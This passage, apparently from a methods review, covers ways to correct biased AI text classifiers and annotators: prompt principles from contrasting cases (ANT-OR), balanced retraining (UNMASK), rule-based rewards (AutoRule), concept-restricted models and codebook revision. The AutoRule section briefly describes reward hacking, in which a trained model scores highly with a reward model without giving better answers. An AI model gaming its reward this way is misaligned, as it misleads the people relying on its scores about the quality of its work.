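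| Reward the model for following rules | if a rule names the feature | poorly, if all rules count equally | partly | partly |
| Replace the model with a rule | yes | yes | yes | yes, if a program can check the features |

Rewriting the definition is an unreliable way to correct the features and weights a model uses, because models often keep to the familiar meaning of a label, as they did in the tests with moved definitions. Adding a sentence such as "naming a group is not in itself hostile" may help, but the researcher has to test whether it does.

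### Principles from contrasting cases

A more specific correction starts from the model's mistakes. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on seven tasks, such as sorting bills by type of purchase, with guidelines adapted from commercial use. Four tasks use text and three use images. Five professional annotators independently labelled all 1,500 items in each task.

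In the ANT-OR method, three copies of a language model label an item and give reasons, and a fourth compares the reasons and picks the final label. The copies were DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus for text and a Qwen3 model for images. A label counts as correct if at least two of the five people gave it.

When a copy gets an item wrong, ANT-OR looks up two similar items that it got right. The language model compares the three and writes a principle that separates the right decisions from the wrong one, and describes when it applies. If a similar principle already exists, the model merges the two. ANT-OR keeps only principles that have been merged at least twice, because a principle from a single mistake may fit only that case.

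ANT-OR uses the principles in two ways. When the model labels a new item, its prompt includes similar past items and the principles attached to them. ANT-OR also works out which copy caused an error and has the language model rewrite that copy's instructions, using the error, a similar item that was labeled correctly, and the relevant principle. It keeps the new instructions only if accuracy improves on the current batch of 20 items.

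One bill from a "Convenience Retail Store" was titled "Personal Transfer Receipt". All the annotators chose "daily necessities", but the uncorrected models chose the category for money transfers because of the word "transfer". After the correction, the models followed the principle that a clear industry keyword in the merchant's name outranks the description of the payment. Both cues were already in the text, so the correction changed how much weight the models gave each one.

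Ke and colleagues used 200 labelled items per task to improve the prompts and 1,000 others to test them.

| | Accuracy, seven tasks | Kappa, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 59.9% | 0.540 |
| Four copies, no correction | 65.4% | 0.560 |
| Four copies, most accurate rival method | 70.2% | 0.575 |
| Four copies, ANT-OR | 74.7% | 0.592 |
| People | 88.9% | 0.605 |

The kappas exclude one medical task, which the study scored with F1 instead. The published averages include that task. On a scale of 100, they are 61.64 for ANT-OR and 63.60 for people.

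ANT-OR looks almost as consistent as people in the last column, but the measure overstates its consistency. The measure treats the model as a sixth annotator alongside the five people, so ten of the 15 pairs it compares consist of two people. Without those pairs, the kappa between the model and a person would be roughly 0.57, up from 0.47 for the uncorrected copies. Both the improvement and the remaining gap are therefore larger than they appear in the table.

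The gains varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 86.4% on judging how identifiable an image is, but only from 92.8% to 93.5% on a medical privacy task where the uncorrected copies already did well. On the four text tasks, removing the principles lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 68.1%. Either removing the retrieved examples or writing principles from the errors without the similar correct items lowered it to about 69.5%.

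The written principles thus added something that examples alone did not, whereas in the study of political texts the codebook added nothing once the prompt contained 20 similar examples. The models here were much larger, which may explain the difference. The principles also dealt only with distinctions the model had got wrong, while much of a codebook covers what a model already does. Ke and colleagues didn't test whether the word "transfer" still influenced the labels, which they could have done by changing the titles of some bills.

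### Training on texts that separate the cue from the label

Training on corrected labels can change any part of the rule, but only if the old rule mislabels enough of the training texts. In the ordinary sample of comments, group names almost always appear with insults. A model that flags group names is rarely wrong on these comments, so more training on them would hardly change it.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a case of this in which part of a model responded to text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on labelled X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images still showed the problem. The annotations correlated with how common the disease was at each institution, so they still predicted the labels, and training never penalised their use.

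Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, therefore select training texts in which the cue doesn't predict the label. A language model proposes surface patterns that a program can search for, such as the word "never". The researchers then check whether the classifier favours the label associated with a pattern even when a text contains the pattern but that label is wrong. If it does, they use another language model to edit the pattern out of some texts and check whether the probability of that label falls.

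The program then sorts the training texts by pattern and correct label and takes the same number of each kind. For group names, this would mean equal numbers of toxic comments with a group name, toxic comments without one, harmless comments with one, and harmless comments without one. The researchers retrain only the classifier's last layer on this balanced set.

These results come from applying the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, which are older models. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test set where words shared by the two sentences are misleading. For toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity group and label was 70.1%, the same as for a version that needs people to mark the identities. The film review classifier did not use any of the proposed patterns, and retraining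 to remove them didn't help, so a correlation in the data is not enough reason to retrain a model.

### Rewards based on extracted rules

Rules can also provide rewards during training. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts them from preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same request with the better one labeled. DeepSeek-R1 is given each pair with its label and asked to justify the preference. It then turns each chain of reasoning into explicit rules and merges overlapping ones, which leaves 1% to 2% of the original number. One remaining rule is that the assistant should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

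During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checks each new answer against every rule. The reward for an answer is:

reward = m + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5 − d

Here m is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained to predict preferences, and d is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. An answer that satisfies every rule gains 2.5 points, and one that satisfies half of them loses 2.5.

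Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with this reward, using rules from 256 preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6% after adjusting for answer length. The best result without the rules was 16.8%. On the test split of the dataset that supplied the rules, the trained model's win rate against the starting model was 77.2%, only 1.1 percentage points above the best alternative. With rules from a different dataset, scores for the second turn of a conversation rose from 7.38 to 7.83 out of 10, while first-turn scores fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

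The extracted rules may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers had also told the checking model to accept an answer only if it was concise. Two variants that dropped this wording, the scaling of the reward, or both scored 14.5% and 16.5% on AlpacaEval, no better than training without the rules. The checks were also somewhat random. When the checking model repeated a judgement 100 times with some randomness, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%.

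AutoRule seems to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from a reward model without giving better answers. When training went through the data twice, the win rates of two of the three comparison models began to fall, while AutoRule's stayed high. However, each test used only 128 requests.

To correct a classifier with AutoRule's method, a researcher would extract rules from the human labels and reward the model for following them. The reward counts every rule equally, so it can't give an insult ten times the weight of a group name. It would also penalise reliance on group names only if a rule mentioned them.

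### Restricting or replacing the model

A researcher who knows which features are legitimate can also build a classifier that uses only those. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) does this with BERT for an insurance company that needed to decide who was at fault in car accidents. An expert defined eight concepts, such as whether the claimant took defensive action, and people marked them in 2,000 accident reports. The model scores each concept by how closely any sentence in the report resembles the marked examples, then predicts fault from a weighted sum of the eight scores. The expert fixed whether each concept counts for or against a label, and training could change only the size of the weights.

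Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8% on the accidents and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a public set of beer reviews, an average loss of 7.34 percentage points. In return, the company could see which concepts led to a decision. However, the correct concept received the highest score for only 46% of the marked accident sentences, so a score named "defensive action" may partly measure something else. Some concepts also nearly restated the label, such as the concept that the insured driver is liable.

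A version that used each sentence's context lost less accuracy on the accidents, reaching 66.3%, but it gave the correct concept the highest score only 20% of the time. How much accuracy the restriction loses therefore depends partly on how strictly the scores have to match the concepts. A newer model than BERT might also recognise the concepts better.

An explicit rule can replace the model altogether. In the invented example, the insult rule matches people's labels slightly better than the model, and it doesn't use group names. Real tasks are rarely this simple. When Kovács and colleagues had RuleChef learn rules for the bank customers' questions from labelled examples, 97.6% of the rules' answers were correct, but the rules found the right label for only 61% of the questions. A platform could send the questions the rules leave unanswered to the language model, though any bias in the model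 would still affect those answers.

Explicit rules are easy to repair. In the court decisions, a rule for finding quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as "1432/03". Kovács and colleagues added one sentence of feedback telling RuleChef never to match such patterns, and the rule's F1 score rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The score for an unrelated category fell by 2.7 points in the same round, but scores can vary by about three points between runs. For comments, someone still has to decide what counts as an insult, and a biased person would reintroduce the bias.

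### Extracting the rule again

A correction can raise agreement even if the model still uses the unwanted feature. Suppose a new prompt makes the model match people exactly in three rows of the invented example, but not in the third row, where it still flags 40 comments. Agreement rises from 89.75% to 92.5%, but the weight of a group name falls only from 0.23 to 0.225.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measured how much of a learned association remained after correction in an image classifier that had come to associate a small patch with cars. The researchers trained it further on pictures of cars without the patch and on correctly labeled pictures of other things with the patch added. Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Adding the patch to other pictures had changed 33.5% of the classifier's labels before this training and still changed about 10% afterward, compared with 1.2% for a classifier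 that had never learned the association.

The researcher should therefore repeat the extraction after any correction, using the same features and form of rule, on comments not used in the correction. These should include comments about groups that the corrective examples didn't mention, since the model may have learned only to accept comments about the groups in those examples. Both versions of the model should label the same comments, so that a change in a weight can't be due to a difference in the sample.

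A lower weight for group names could also mean that the model now relies on a related cue, such as a religious custom. To check for this, the researcher can collect new feature proposals from the corrected model's labels and then edit those features in matched pairs. *Belief-Sim* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two versions of the same Qwen model. Removing or altering a misleading cue changed 11% of the labels when the whole model had been trained, and none when only its final part had been trained.

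### Revising the codebook or the human labels instead

If the human labels are wrong, correcting the model to match them makes it worse, as it would in the dementia study. Even when there is no external outcome to check the labels against, the labeling guideline may be at fault. Ke and colleagues give the example of a bill from the "Leisure Tea House", which three annotators filed under food and two under leisure. The guideline puts beverages under food and places such as bars and card rooms under leisure, so both answers follow it. Training a model to copy the majority would teach it an arbitrary choice, but adding a sentence to the guideline could settle how to label bills from tea houses.

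The researchers designed their annotation process to find such gaps early. All ten annotators labelled about 50 items per task, and the researchers collected their questions, answered them and revised the guideline before the main round began. On the task of classifying posts from a question-and-answer website, at least four of the five annotators still agreed on only 44.8% of the items, despite a guideline of more than 27,000 characters. For items on which annotators disagree, it may be better to keep their differing labels and leave the model unchanged if a reasonable reader could choose its label.

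The danger is that a platform will change its policy to match the model because that is easier than changing the model. If the policy treated group names as a sign of hostility, the 30 extra comments would no longer count as mistakes, but the people who wrote them would be no better off. The platform should base what the policy covers on the policy's purpose, not on the model's labels.

If people recheck only the 41 comments where the model and the human labels disagree, agreement can only rise, because with two classes any label they change will then match the model's. They should also recheck a random sample of the other 359 comments, where the model and the first labellers may have made the same mistake. They should not see any of the earlier labels while they do this.
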